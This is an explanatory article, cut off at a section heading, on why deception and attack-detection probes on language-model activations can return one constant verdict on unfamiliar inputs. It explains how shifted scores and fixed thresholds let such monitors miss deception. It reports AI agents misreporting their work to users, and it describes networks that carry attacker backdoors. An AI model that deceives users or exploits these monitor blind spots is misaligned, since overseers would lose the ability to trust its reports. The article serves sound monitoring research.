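# Default verdicts of classifiers on out-of-distribution inputs

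## Classifiers on activations and the three meanings of a constant verdict

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as spam and legitimate mail, or honest and deceptive text. Developers usually train a classifier by adjusting it until its answers match a set of labelled examples. Training does not determine what the classifier will do with inputs unlike those examples. It may give scattered wrong answers, or it may give every such input the same answer, regardless of how the inputs differ. That answer looks like an ordinary verdict. People who monitor large language models (the systems behind chatbots) encounter this problem because many of them rely on small classifiers that take the model's internal state as input.

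Suppose a team has a classifier of this sort for deception, and it did well on the short question-and-answer exchanges in the team's tests. The team now runs it on 200 transcripts of a new kind, in which an AI agent books travel and reports back to a user. It answers "no", not deceptive, 200 times. That result could mean any of the following:

1. The agent was honest in all 200 transcripts, so "no" is the true answer throughout.
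2. The internal state that the classifier receives carries no information about deception. Perhaps the model never represents the difference, or the team recorded the wrong part of it. Any classifier would have to guess.
3. The information is there and the classifier does not turn it into a verdict. Some of the transcripts are deceptive, a better classifier given the same numbers would catch them, and this one answers "no" regardless.

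A default verdict is the answer a classifier gives when changes in the input no longer change its verdict. It can be correct by accident, since a classifier that always answers "honest" will be right about 200 honest transcripts. What the team should do next depends heavily on why the verdict is constant. If the agent was honest, the team can trust it. If the activations lack the information needed to detect dishonesty, the team should record something else. If the activations contain that information but the classifier doesn't use it, the team should repair the classifier.

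### From activations to a yes or no

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a vector of numbers for each token, then updates that vector at each of a stack of layers. These vectors are the model's activations, and in current models each has thousands of entries. A single entry rarely has an obvious meaning, but directions in the space of activations sometimes do. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, gave models from Meta's LLaMA-2 family simple statements about cities, translations and the sizes of numbers. In the larger models, the activations for true statements were separated from those for false ones along a roughly straight line. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, offered a possible explanation. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements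 in the training text, a model that separates true from false predicts the next words better.

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained on another model's activations. A linear probe holds a vector of weights w, as long as the activation vector h, and a single number b, the bias. Its score is

s = w·h + b

where w·h means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. Take an activation with only three entries, h = (2, −1, 0.5), with weights w = (0.5, 1, −2) and bias b = 0.3. The products are 1, −1 and −1, which sum to −1, and adding the bias gives a score of −0.7. The probe then compares the score with a threshold, the cut-off above which it answers "yes". With the threshold at 0, the verdict is "no". A transcript has one activation vector per token, so the probe also needs a rule for pooling many scores into one, such as taking their average or their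 maximum.

The weights come from training data, which can be quite simple for deception probes. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard recipe. Researchers take a couple of hundred true statements of fact and present each one twice as the model's own response, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. They leave out the last five tokens, so that the statement could still end truthfully or falsely, and train the probe to tell which instruction came before. They hope the probe picks up an intention to deceive that is also present in insider trading or in a doctored progress report.

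Two other kinds of classifier reach a binary verdict through words. An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to answer natural-language questions about activations it receives as input. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) use a prompt that contains the layer number, a row of placeholder characters and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, they rescale one recorded activation vector to the length of the oracle's own activation there and add it to that activation. The oracle then writes its answer. Its training data included seven existing classification datasets recast as yes-or-no questions.

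A language model can also be given the text and asked a question about it, with no need for a classifier on activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) does this with several of Google's Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and takes the verdict from the reply. Although this method sets no threshold, it works much like applying one. The model assigns probabilities to "yes" and "no", and if it writes the more likely word, it in effect compares the difference between them with zero.

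### Unfamiliar inputs and the measures of a classifier

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one drawn from a different distribution than the classifier's training data. For example, the attack prompts in Kramár and colleagues' main training set had fewer than 10,000 tokens, while the long prompts in their test averaged more than 900,000. The difference can also be less obvious. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained probes on a mixture of 29 public datasets to detect malicious prompts. Accuracy was above 99% on new examples from the same mixture, but fell to between 77% and 81% on whole datasets held out of training, although the task was the same.

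*Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) notes that researchers do not agree on one definition of the term. Unfamiliar inputs do not always produce a constant answer. The paper tested image classifiers on microscopy images and rangoli, a South Asian form of floor decoration. The classifiers had no category for either, and they scattered the pictures over many unrelated labels. A yes-or-no classifier has much less room to scatter its answers, which may be part of why constant verdicts are a particular worry for this kind of classifier.

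Sensitivity and specificity are standard measures of a classifier's performance. Suppose that 10 of the 200 travel transcripts are deceptive and 190 are honest. Sensitivity is the share of actual positives that the classifier flags, so a probe that flags 8 of the 10 deceptive transcripts has a sensitivity of 80%. Specificity is the share of actual negatives that it clears, so a probe that clears 171 of the 190 honest transcripts has a specificity of 90%. Both depend on the threshold, and lowering it raises sensitivity but reduces specificity.

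AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a probe scores two deceptive transcripts −1 and −4, and three honest ones −2, −5 and −6. The deceptive transcript scores higher in five of the six possible deceptive-honest pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Yet with the threshold at 0, the probe answers "no" to all five transcripts. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) point out in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* that AUROC measures only the order of the scores, and add that no threshold is comparable between familiar and OOD data.

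Real probes show the same gap between ranking and verdict. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had AI agents carry out everyday tasks in simulated applications, under conditions that pushed them towards misreporting. A language model then judged each agent's report against the record of what it had done. One of the team's probes, built to detect explicit false claims, reached an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 deceptive and 295 other runs. With a threshold set to raise false alarms on 1% of neutral turns, it caught 7 of the 37 deceptive runs (18.9%). The same probe, with the same ranking of runs, caught 21 when the threshold allowed 2% false alarms and all 37 when it allowed 5%.

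The last term, prior lean, is the classifier's tendency towards yes or no before it has any evidence from the input. Suppose a language model is asked whether a transcript is deceptive, with a blank where the transcript should be, and gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 and "no" 0.8. It leans four to one towards "no", so a real transcript has to supply evidence stronger than four to one for "yes" to change the verdict. In a linear probe, the bias can act as the prior lean. If b is −2 and the threshold is 0, every activation for which w·h is below 2 gets a "no", including those for which it is zero. Marks and Tegmark found such a lean when they had a language model label statements "TRUE" or "FALSE". They moved the cut-off on the difference between the two probabilities until half of the statements were labelled true, and performance improved by a few percentage points. When the input contributes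 nothing usable, the lean alone decides the verdict. A natural value for the lean to take in training is the optimal constant solution, the single prediction that minimises average training loss when the input is ignored.

### How accuracy hides a constant "no"

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is the measure people reach for first, and on this problem it misleads badly. Here is the probe from the worked example beside a classifier that answers "no" to everything:

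| On 10 deceptive and 190 honest transcripts | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that catches 8 and raises 19 false alarms | 80% | 90% | 89.5% |
| Constant "no" | 0% | 100% | 95% |

The constant "no" is more accurate than the probe. Its accuracy is 95% because 5% of the cases are positive, and it would be 99% if 1% were. Averaging sensitivity and specificity gives a more sensible ranking, with the probe at 85% and the constant "no" at 50%. Deception is presumably rare in ordinary use, where a monitor has the most work to do, so accuracy would overrate a constant "no" most there.

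Kramár and colleagues report a very similar result. Their simplest probe averages a linear score over all the tokens of a prompt. On long prompts it missed 99.13% of the attacks and flagged 0.5% of the harmless traffic, which makes its verdict a nearly constant "no". Its overall test error was only 6.18%, because the team's error measure weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, a defensible choice when attacks are rare, and also averages in tests on which the probe did better. By that measure the probe scored better than a variant that missed just 1.73% of the long attacks but flagged 13.55% of the long harmless prompts. Another of the team's probes came close to a constant "yes" on long prompts, missing none of the attacks and flagging 82.14% of the harmless prompts.

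The share of positives can also change while the classifier stays the same. In an audit of a widely used fake-news dataset, *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) tested classifiers on topics absent from their training, where the share of positives fell from 46.1% to 11.9%. One classifier's precision, the proportion of its "yes" verdicts that were correct, dropped from 99% to 70%, although it still caught 95% of the positives. AUROC stayed high, and the drop in precision could not have been predicted from a single summary number computed on the old data.

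All of these measures require labeled examples of both honest and deceptive transcripts. If all 200 travel transcripts are honest, sensitivity and AUROC are undefined because there are no deceptive transcripts to detect or rank. Accuracy then equals specificity, and a classifier that always answers "no" scores 100% on both.

### What 200 identical verdicts leave open

Each of the three meanings has real examples. Honesty throughout may explain a result from Zhang and colleagues, whose judge detected no deception in any of the 472 runs of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on which it reached a decision. The same judge detected deception in 114 of 459 runs of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it was able to answer "yes", though it could in principle miss whatever form deception takes in Claude's reports.

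Showing that information is missing from a model's activations is harder. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, but reached 70–80% accuracy on models above 7 billion. The small models may not represent the distinction, or they may represent it in a nonlinear form that a linear probe can't detect.

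There is better evidence for cases where the activations contain information that the classifier doesn't use, because a second classifier can find what the first one missed. The long prompts of Kramár and colleagues are one such case. Their averaging probe missed nearly all of the attacks. Another probe on the same model's activations, which used a learned weighting of tokens and had long prompts in its training data, missed only 1.34%. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, traced the fragility of deception probes on Google's Gemma 3 models to narrow training data. Probes trained on a wider range of writing styles reached an average AUROC of 0.979 to 0.983 on styles that weren't in their training data.

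Natarajan and colleagues found a similar contrast across ten deception datasets. The standard probe averaged an AUROC of 0.689, but its AUROC was only 0.374 on a dataset of lies told under pressure, which means that honest answers usually scored higher than deceptive ones. Probes trained on examples from each dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. That last figure calls for a little caution, because a probe trained and tested on the same dataset may rely on a quirk of the dataset that happens to correlate with deception.

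The same doubt applies to the original probe. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) examined eight existing probes for truth, lies or deception and found that many of them strongly track something else, such as whether the model is following its instructions. One test asked for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, then compared the wrong answer in square brackets with the right answer in round ones. A probe that tracks instruction-following would rate the wrong answer as more truthful. On 200 transcripts in which the agent always follows instructions, such a probe could return "no" every time, however often the agent lies. Its score would still depend on the input, but on a property that is the same in all 200 transcripts.

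So the team cannot rule out any of the three meanings on general grounds, and the verdicts do not help. Given 200 honest transcripts, a perfect classifier outputs "no" 200 times with probability 1, and so does a classifier stuck on "no". If the team thought these two possibilities equally likely beforehand, it should still think so afterwards, even if another 2,000 transcripts gave the same result.

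A constant verdict is slightly more informative when the classifier is imperfect. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, a working probe should flag about two of 200 honest transcripts, and it would flag none only about 13% of the time (0.99 to the power 200). Seeing no flags would therefore be about seven times as likely with a stuck classifier as with a working one. But the 1% comes from the old kind of transcript, and the team does not know whether it holds for the new kind. Kramár and colleagues could recognise their 99.13% as a failure because they had put the attacks into the long prompts themselves. The team with the travel transcripts has 200 verdicts and no labels, so to learn more it needs inputs whose correct answer it already knows.

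## How networks fall back to a constant prediction on unfamiliar inputs

Inputs with known answers can show the team that its classifier has stopped responding, but not why a classifier that did well in testing would settle on one answer elsewhere. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) offered an explanation for whole neural networks in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They observed that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's predictions often drift towards a constant. This constant is close to the optimal constant solution (OCS), the best prediction the network could make without any input. The finding runs against the common view that networks behave erratically on OOD inputs and are often confidently wrong. But a theorem and experiments also support the common view, so it matters when each applies.

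### The best prediction without an input

Imagine that a network must give the same prediction f for all N examples in its training data. Example i has the label yᵢ, and the loss L(f, yᵢ) is the penalty for predicting f when the label is yᵢ. The OCS is the value with the lowest average penalty:

f* = the f that minimises (1/N) Σ L(f, yᵢ)

Only the labels and the choice of loss enter into it.

The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy. If a yes-or-no classifier outputs a probability p of "yes", its cross-entropy loss is −log p on a positive example and −log(1 − p) on a negative one. When a share q of the training examples is positive, the average loss of a constant p is

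−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

The slope of this expression with respect to p is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero exactly when p = q. So the OCS is the share of positives in the training data. By the same argument, the OCS for more than two classes is each class's share of the training data.

Under squared error, the average loss of a constant prediction f is (1/N) Σ (f − yᵢ)². Its slope, (2/N) Σ (f − yᵢ), is zero when f is the mean of the labels. If "yes" is 1 and "no" is 0, that mean is again the share of positives, so both losses give the same constant prediction for a yes-or-no classifier.

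A classifier trained on data with 10% positives outputs 0.1 for every input if it drifts all the way to the OCS. With a cut-off of 0.5, it then classifies every input as negative. The classifier converts a score s to a probability with 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so an output of 0.1 corresponds to a score of about −2.2.

When half the training examples are positive, the OCS is a probability of 0.5, or a score of 0, which is exactly the decision threshold. The default verdict then depends on whatever small offset remains in the network. An offset of −0.05 gives a probability of 0.488, so the classifier would answer "no" for every transcript in a set of 200, while an offset of +0.05 would make it answer "yes" for all of them. The standard training set for deception probes is balanced in this way. The rarity of deception in actual use does not affect the OCS.

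A classifier can give constant verdicts well before it reaches the OCS. Suppose its score is the sum of evidence from the input and a constant b, and that on familiar inputs the evidence is +5 for a positive and −5 for a negative. On unfamiliar inputs, only a fraction of the evidence survives:

| Evidence that survives | Scores with b = 0 (positive, negative) | Verdicts | Scores with b = −2.2 (positive, negative) | Verdicts |
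|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5, −5 | yes, no | 2.8, −7.2 | yes, no |
| 25% | 1.25, −1.25 | yes, no | −0.95, −3.45 | no, no |
| 0% | 0, 0 | tie | −2.2, −2.2 | no, no |

With no lean, the verdicts stay correct until almost all the evidence is gone. With a lean of −2.2, the classifier answers "no" to everything once less than 44% of the evidence remains, even though the positive still scores above the negative and the AUROC is still 1. A constant verdict therefore requires both a loss of evidence and a lean, and with a larger lean, a smaller loss is enough.

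### How the drift shows up in experiments

Kang and colleagues began with two small demonstrations. In the first, they trained networks on upright handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and tested them on sixes rotated by increasing angles. In the second, they trained networks on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested them on pictures of cars with increasing noise. In both cases, the average prediction moved closer to the optimal constant solution (OCS) as the distortion grew.

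In a classifier with equal class shares, a drift to the OCS looks the same as distorted inputs simply making all the outputs smaller. The team therefore also trained networks to predict a mean and a spread for a numerical label. For these networks, the OCS is the mean and spread of all the training labels, and that spread is usually much wider than the uncertainty about any single input. The predicted spread grew with the distortion, as expected if the networks revert to the OCS rather than simply shrink their outputs.

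The main experiments covered eight datasets, and most of the shifts were natural. Networks trained on photographs were tested on sketches and other renditions of the same objects. A network trained on skin images from some countries was tested on patients from others, and one trained on Amazon reviews was tested on reviews by other users. The image networks were ResNets and VGG-style networks, two standard designs built from convolutions (filters that slide across the picture). The text network was DistilBERT, a small language model that uses the transformer design behind current chatbots.

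To measure how OOD a dataset was, the team trained a second, simple classifier to tell training data from test data. The OOD score is the average probability this classifier gives that a test input came from the test set. It is 0.5 when the two sets look alike and 1 when the classifier can separate them perfectly. For classification models, the team measured distance from the OCS with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With an OCS of 0.5, a prediction of 0.99 has a distance of about 0.64 and a prediction of 0.6 has a distance of about 0.02. Datasets with higher OOD scores had predictions closer to the OCS, fairly consistently across losses, network designs and kinds of shift.

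The measurements have limits, some of which the authors point out. The OOD score rises whenever the training and test sets are distinguishable, so a test set containing only one familiar kind of training example would score high even though the network handles it well. The distance is informative only if the test sets have roughly the same mix of labels. To amplify the shift in the Amazon reviews, the team kept only those the network had misclassified. A network is probably less sure of the reviews it gets wrong, so this selection may account for some of the drift in the only text dataset of the eight.

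A network's predictions can be close to the OCS without every input getting the same label. When ten classes are equally common, the OCS gives each a probability of 0.1, so tiny differences between inputs determine the label when a network's predictions are close to it. This is compatible with the scattered labels that image classifiers gave to microscopy images and rangoli. Kang and colleagues measured how close the probabilities came to the OCS, but whether every input then gets the same label also depends on how unequal the OCS probabilities are.

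Some inputs moved predictions away from the OCS. The team altered MNIST digits with an adversarial method, which changes pixels in whatever direction most increases the network's error. The altered images were more OOD than the originals, yet the predictions lay further from the OCS. The same happened with some inputs to networks that estimate age from photographs of faces. Blurring the photographs moved the estimates towards the OCS, but impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, raised them away from it. The researchers suggest that the networks had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, the noise raised the estimates in the same way that real wrinkles would.

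### Shrinking features and leftover constants

The proposed mechanism starts with how a layer processes its input. A layer multiplies a vector of features φ by a weight matrix W, adds a bias vector b, and applies a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of Wφ is the dot product of φ with one row of W, so any part of φ at right angles to all the rows contributes nothing to Wφ.

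If a layer's weight matrix has the rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the vector (3, 4, 0) has length 5, and so does its product with the matrix. The vector (0, 3, 4) also has length 5, but its product has length 3. The product for (0, 0, 5) is zero, so only the bias determines the layer's output, which is the same for every vector with a zero product.

Kang and colleagues argue that the weight matrices of a trained network respond mainly to the small set of directions that training inputs use. The features of an OOD input lie partly outside that set, so each layer passes on less of them, and the losses compound. If each of four successive layers passed on 60% of the features' length, about 13% would remain. By the final layer, the biases account for nearly all of the output.

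The team checked each link of this argument on a four-layer MNIST network and on a ResNet with 20 layers trained on CIFAR10:

- They compared the squared length of Wφ for distorted and ordinary inputs at each layer. In the later layers it fell steadily as the distortion grew.
- They measured how much of a feature vector's length lies along the directions to which the next weight matrix responds most strongly. That proportion also fell.
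- They replaced the features near the end of the network with zeros and let the biases run through to the output. The result closely matched the OCS, both for a network trained with cross-entropy and for one trained with squared error.

The two exceptions fit this explanation. Adversarial digits produced longer feature vectors than ordinary digits throughout the network, and impulse noise lengthened the features of the age networks, whereas blurring shortened them. In these experiments, feature length was a more reliable guide than the degree of unfamiliarity to the direction in which predictions moved. This evidence is correlational. A stronger test would be to stretch the shortened features back to their usual length and check whether the predictions recover.

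Training does not guarantee that these constants match the OCS. At the minimum of cross-entropy, an unrestricted bias in the output layer makes the average prediction over the training data equal the share of positives. This constrains the average over inputs that have features, but not the output when the features are zero. Suppose ordinary features always add about +3 to the score, for positives and negatives alike. Training will set the bias about 3 lower to compensate, so when those features disappear, the classifier will predict "no" more strongly than the class shares justify. The match that Kang and colleagues found is therefore an empirical result about their networks, and other networks could have a different constant.

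The team found similar trends in otherwise identical networks trained with batch normalisation, with layer normalisation and with neither, on both MNIST and CIFAR10. Normalisation layers could have interfered with the mechanism because they rescale features. Batch normalisation does so with averages stored during training, while layer normalisation brings each input's feature vector to a standard size. Layer normalisation can restore a vector's length but not its direction, so a vector at right angles to the next weight matrix still produces almost no output. The same analysis of a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, gave similar results on sketches and artistic renditions.

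### What the theorem covers

Kang and colleagues also prove part of the account for a simplified network, a binary classifier with L layers, ReLU activations and no biases. All inputs have a length of at most 1. Training follows gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and drives the loss to zero.

For such a network, they show that features of training inputs must be fairly long on average if the network classifies its training data by a clear margin. They then use earlier results according to which gradient flow favours solutions with small weights. In deep and wide networks, such solutions have weight matrices close to rank one, which means that each layer lets through little more than a single direction. Suppose the features of OOD inputs, at some layer, have an average component of at most ε along that direction. The average size of the final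 output is then at most about

C₀ (ε + C₂^(−1/L) · √((L + 1)/L))

where C₀ and C₂ are constants. This bound is weaker than the surrounding text suggests. Its second term approaches 1 as the network gets deeper, so even with ε = 0 the formula allows a sizeable output. The proof does contain a tighter expression, which goes to zero with depth, but then replaces it with the looser one.

A separate result covers networks whose only bias is at the output. With labels of +1 and −1, that bias is proportional to the sum of the labels of the margin points, the training examples closest to the decision boundary. If most margin points are negative, the bias favours "no". It approximates the optimal constant solution (OCS) only if the margin points have the same mix of labels as the whole training set. In a dataset with 10% positives, the share of positives among the margin points could well be higher,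 and the bias would then favour "no" less strongly than the overall class proportions would suggest.

The theorem leaves out biases in the hidden layers, normalisation, and the attention layers in transformers. Its argument about rank assumes that training finds the best solution overall, but gradient flow is only guaranteed to approach a stationary point, where small changes bring no immediate gain. Most importantly, the theorem does not prove that OOD features fail to align with the favoured direction. The authors hypothesise this, reasoning that nothing in training aligns them, and their measurements on real networks support the hypothesis.

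### Confident predictions far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that as almost any input x is multiplied by a growing number α, a ReLU classifier's confidence (the highest probability it gives to any class) approaches 100%. This looks like the opposite of falling back to a constant prediction.

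The proof rests on the shape of ReLU. As long as the same units stay switched on, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant. The space of inputs therefore divides into a finite number of regions, each with its own linear function. Someone who walks outwards from the origin through x, 2x, 3x and so on will eventually enter a last region and never leave it. There, the score of class k is

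α (vₖ · x) + aₖ

where vₖ and aₖ are fixed. The constants aₖ stay the same while the first term grows, so the class with the largest vₖ · x pulls ahead without limit. The only condition is that no two classes have the same vₖ, which is very unlikely in a trained network.

With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores. Suppose the "yes" score minus the "no" score is 0.5α − 2.2, where α is the strength of the input. At α = 1 the difference is −1.7, and the classifier gives "yes" a probability of 0.15, near the 0.1 that the constant alone would give. At α = 10 the probability is 0.94, and at α = 20 it is above 0.999. The classifier therefore stays near its constant prediction of "no" only when the input is weak.

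Pixel values have a maximum, so nobody can scale up an image indefinitely. Hein and colleagues therefore also measured ordinary classifiers on real images and on noise. For adversarial noise, they started from a noise image and shifted each pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, to make the classifier as confident as possible. The average confidence was as follows (SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers, and CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small photographs):

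| Trained on | Own test images | Another dataset | Noise | Adversarial noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.991 | 0.654 (clothing) | 0.463 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 0.980 | 0.732 (CIFAR-10) | 0.720 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.800 (SVHN) | 0.825 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.751 | 0.570 (SVHN) | 0.614 | 1.000 |

In the columns for other datasets and for noise, confidence is lower than on familiar images, which is consistent with the direction of drift that Kang and colleagues reported. But it is still far from the OCS. If a classifier with ten equally common classes reverted completely, its confidence would be 0.1, whereas the CIFAR-10 classifier averaged 0.825 on noise. The last column shows that a deliberate search can also find images with no recognisable content that a network classifies with complete certainty.

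Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise images by a factor α until the classifier was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN. They then clipped the images to the permitted range, which set every pixel above the maximum to full brightness. At a factor of 8.1, this affects nearly nine pixels in ten and leaves the image almost blank. The classifiers were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the clipped images. Limiting the input range therefore does not rule out confident extrapolation, and an image far from the training data can lead to either confident extrapolation or a fallback to the constant prediction.

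Under the theorem, the winning class for a distant input x depends on the direction of x, so distant inputs in different directions may get different confident verdicts. A batch will get a single verdict only if its inputs share a direction, for instance because they all differ from the training data in the same way.

### When to expect each behaviour

*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) makes the most explicit attempt to reconcile the two results, accepting both but assigning them to different settings. It argues that probabilities cannot grow without limit, that normalisation layers keep activations bounded, and that in high dimensions the output for a sufficiently distant input depends on little more than the network's bias. It attributes divergence to networks that predict an unbounded number and have no normalisation.

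This division is only partly convincing. Hein and colleagues' result is itself about probabilities. Although a probability can't exceed 1, it can approach 1 for the wrong class as the scores behind it grow without limit. Reversion also doesn't require normalisation, since Kang and colleagues found similar trends in networks without it. Layer normalisation does block one route to confident extrapolation, because it rescales each feature vector, so multiplying the vector by 100 makes almost no difference to the result. Batch normalisation doesn't block this route, because after training it applies fixed numbers learned from the training data, so a vector 100 times as long stays very long.

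Rocha and colleagues argue for the division without testing it, but their experiments on simpler networks offer some support. They trained small networks to compute x² for x between −3 and 3, then tested them outside that range. The output of a ReLU network continued in a straight line. The output of a network of sigmoid units, which level off at both ends, settled near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. These constants are far from the OCS, which is about 3 for x² over the training interval, so a network can settle on a constant without reaching the optimal one.

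Their other networks used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in transformers. Of 15 such networks, 14 diverged in both directions. In the remaining one, every input weight was positive, so for large negative x all the units switched off and the output returned to the final bias. This is the simplest case of Kang and colleagues' mechanism.

In all these cases, the outcome depends on how strong the signal reaching the last layers is compared with the constants there. If an input misses the directions the network responds to, its feature vector is short and the constants determine the prediction. Inputs that line up with those directions, or are very large, produce long feature vectors and a confident verdict. Kang and colleagues' theorem avoids the second case by limiting inputs to a length of 1. Their bias-free network doubles its output when the input doubles, so without that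 limit, a long enough input could get a large score from only a slight overlap with the favoured direction.

A network can also stop responding to its input when its features are very large but carry almost no information about that input. In *APEX*, Ren, Luo and Li (2026) add random noise to the activations after every layer of a trained network and repeat the run up to 1,000 times per input. They prove that the class scores are then the sum of two parts, the noise strength σ multiplied by a term that does not depend on the input, and a remainder that never exceeds some bound C. Let δ be the gap between the two leading classes in the input-independent term. Once σ is larger than 2C/δ, the winning class for a given draw of the noise is the same for every input, so over many draws every input yields the same distribution of answers.

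The proof does not show that this common distribution equals the OCS, and some experiments suggest that the two can differ considerably. Ren and colleagues tested networks with a backdoor, which an attacker creates by adding a small fraction of doctored examples to the training data so that the network learns to associate a trigger pattern with a class the attacker chose. Under strong activation noise, the great majority of runs ended in the attacker's class even without the trigger, while networks without a backdoor spread their answers over many classes. The OCS would not predict this difference, because a small fraction of doctored examples barely changes each class's share of the training data.

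Unlike noise on the activations, noise on the input images tended to push the predictions of ordinary networks trained on CIFAR-100 onto one dominant class. Either account could explain this. The classes in CIFAR-100 are equally common, so a network close to its OCS would give them nearly equal probabilities, and a small offset could put the same class on top each time. Alternatively, the noisy images could share a direction in which one class gets a probability close to 1. Ren and colleagues recorded only the winning class in each run, not the probabilities needed to tell the two explanations apart.

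### Large transformers

The explanation based on shrinking features appears to be untested on large transformers. Kang and colleagues studied only one transformer, DistilBERT, and reported how its predictions changed on the Amazon reviews, but did not measure its features or accumulated biases. The drift toward a constant prediction may well occur in larger language models too, though not necessarily for the same reason.

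This would be difficult to test because, as *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) points out, it is hard to say what is truly OOD for a model trained on an enormous range of text. That study used a small model trained from scratch on simple machine-written stories, which almost certainly contained no typing errors, and then introduced such errors itself. This gives a clean measure of unfamiliarity, but the model is unlike the ones people want to monitor.

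The structure of transformers also gives reasons for caution. A transformer's layers add their results to a running vector instead of replacing it. If one layer responds weakly to an unfamiliar input, it adds little, but the vector keeps everything already in it, so weak responses need not compound as they do in a plain stack of layers. Many current language models, including Meta's LLaMA-2, also have no bias vectors in their linear layers, so they have fewer constant terms to fall back on. When Ren and colleagues put backdoors into a small image transformer, its answers first concentrated on the attacker's class as the activation noise increased, then partly spread out again. This collapse was weaker than in the convolutional networks.

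*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) reports evidence of a third behaviour in TabPFN, a different kind of pretrained model that makes predictions from tables of data. TabPFN kept its outputs within the range of the training outputs when the correct values lay outside it. This is a weaker property than returning to the mean, and the result gives no information about the size of the model's features.

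Hein and colleagues' theorem does not carry over directly to text either, because text consists of tokens from a fixed vocabulary and a sentence cannot be multiplied by 100. A probe, by contrast, takes activations as input, and these can vary in both length and direction. It also has a single layer, so there are no intermediate layers in which the signal could shrink. Its score on an unfamiliar transcript depends only on where the activation lies along w and on the bias b.

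## How a fixed threshold turns shifted probe scores into one verdict

A linear probe computes a single sum, s = w·h + b, which makes its constant verdicts easier to explain than those of a deep network. Suppose the activations of a new kind of transcript all differ from the training activations by the same vector d. The new score is

w·(h + d) + b = s + w·d

so every score moves by the same amount, w·d. If that amount is a large negative number, all the scores land below the threshold and the probe answers "no" every time. The scores are still in their old order, with the deceptive transcripts above the honest ones.

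A probe also gives all the new inputs the same verdict when their scores are identical. This happens if the new activations differ from one another only in directions orthogonal to the probe's weight vector w, because they then all have the same dot product with w. The scores can't be used to rank these inputs.

For the three-entry probe from earlier, with w = (0.5, 1, −2) and b = 0.3, adding d = (0, −1, 2) to an activation lowers its score by 5. Adding (4, 2, 2), a vector about twice as long, does not change the score, because 2 + 2 − 4 = 0. For example, the activations (1, 1, 1) and (5, 3, 3) differ by that vector, and both score −0.2.

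The size of a change in the activations therefore doesn't reliably predict its effect on the verdicts. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with w, so a random shift would have little effect on the probe's score for its size. But real shifts are not random. If a probe for harmful requests gives weight to alarming vocabulary, the activations for a batch of harmless security questions will all shift in the same direction along w.

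### Three batches that all get a "no"

Suppose a deception probe's scores on familiar transcripts follow normal distributions, with mean −2 for honest transcripts, mean +2 for deceptive ones and a standard deviation of 1. The threshold is 0. Here are three things that could happen to the scores on a new kind of transcript:

| Scores | Honest mean | Deceptive mean | Standard deviation | "Yes" to honest | "Yes" to deceptive | AUROC |
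|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar transcripts | −2 | +2 | 1 | 2.3% | 97.7% | 0.998 |
| Case A: subtract 5 | −7 | −3 | 1 | almost 0% | 0.13% | 0.998 |
| Case B: multiply by 0.1, subtract 1 | −1.2 | −0.8 | 0.1 | almost 0% | almost 0% | 0.998 |
| Case C: same mean for both classes | −1 | −1 | 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.003% | 0.5 |

Case A is the common shift, with w·d = −5. Case B adds a loss of signal, similar to the shrinking features of deep networks. In case C, the difference between deceptive and honest transcripts no longer lies along w.

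On 200 transcripts, all three cases would very probably produce 200 negative verdicts. Changing the threshold to −5 in case A, or −1 in case B, would restore the original performance. No threshold would help in case C, although a probe with different weights might.

Case C produces a constant verdict only because its standard deviation is small. With a standard deviation of 1, about 16% of the transcripts in each class would still score above 0, and the probe would answer "yes" to about 32 of 200. Those verdicts would be just as useless, but skewed rather than constant. A probe that has lost the ranking gives one answer only if its scores also cluster on one side of the threshold.

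### Separation and placement

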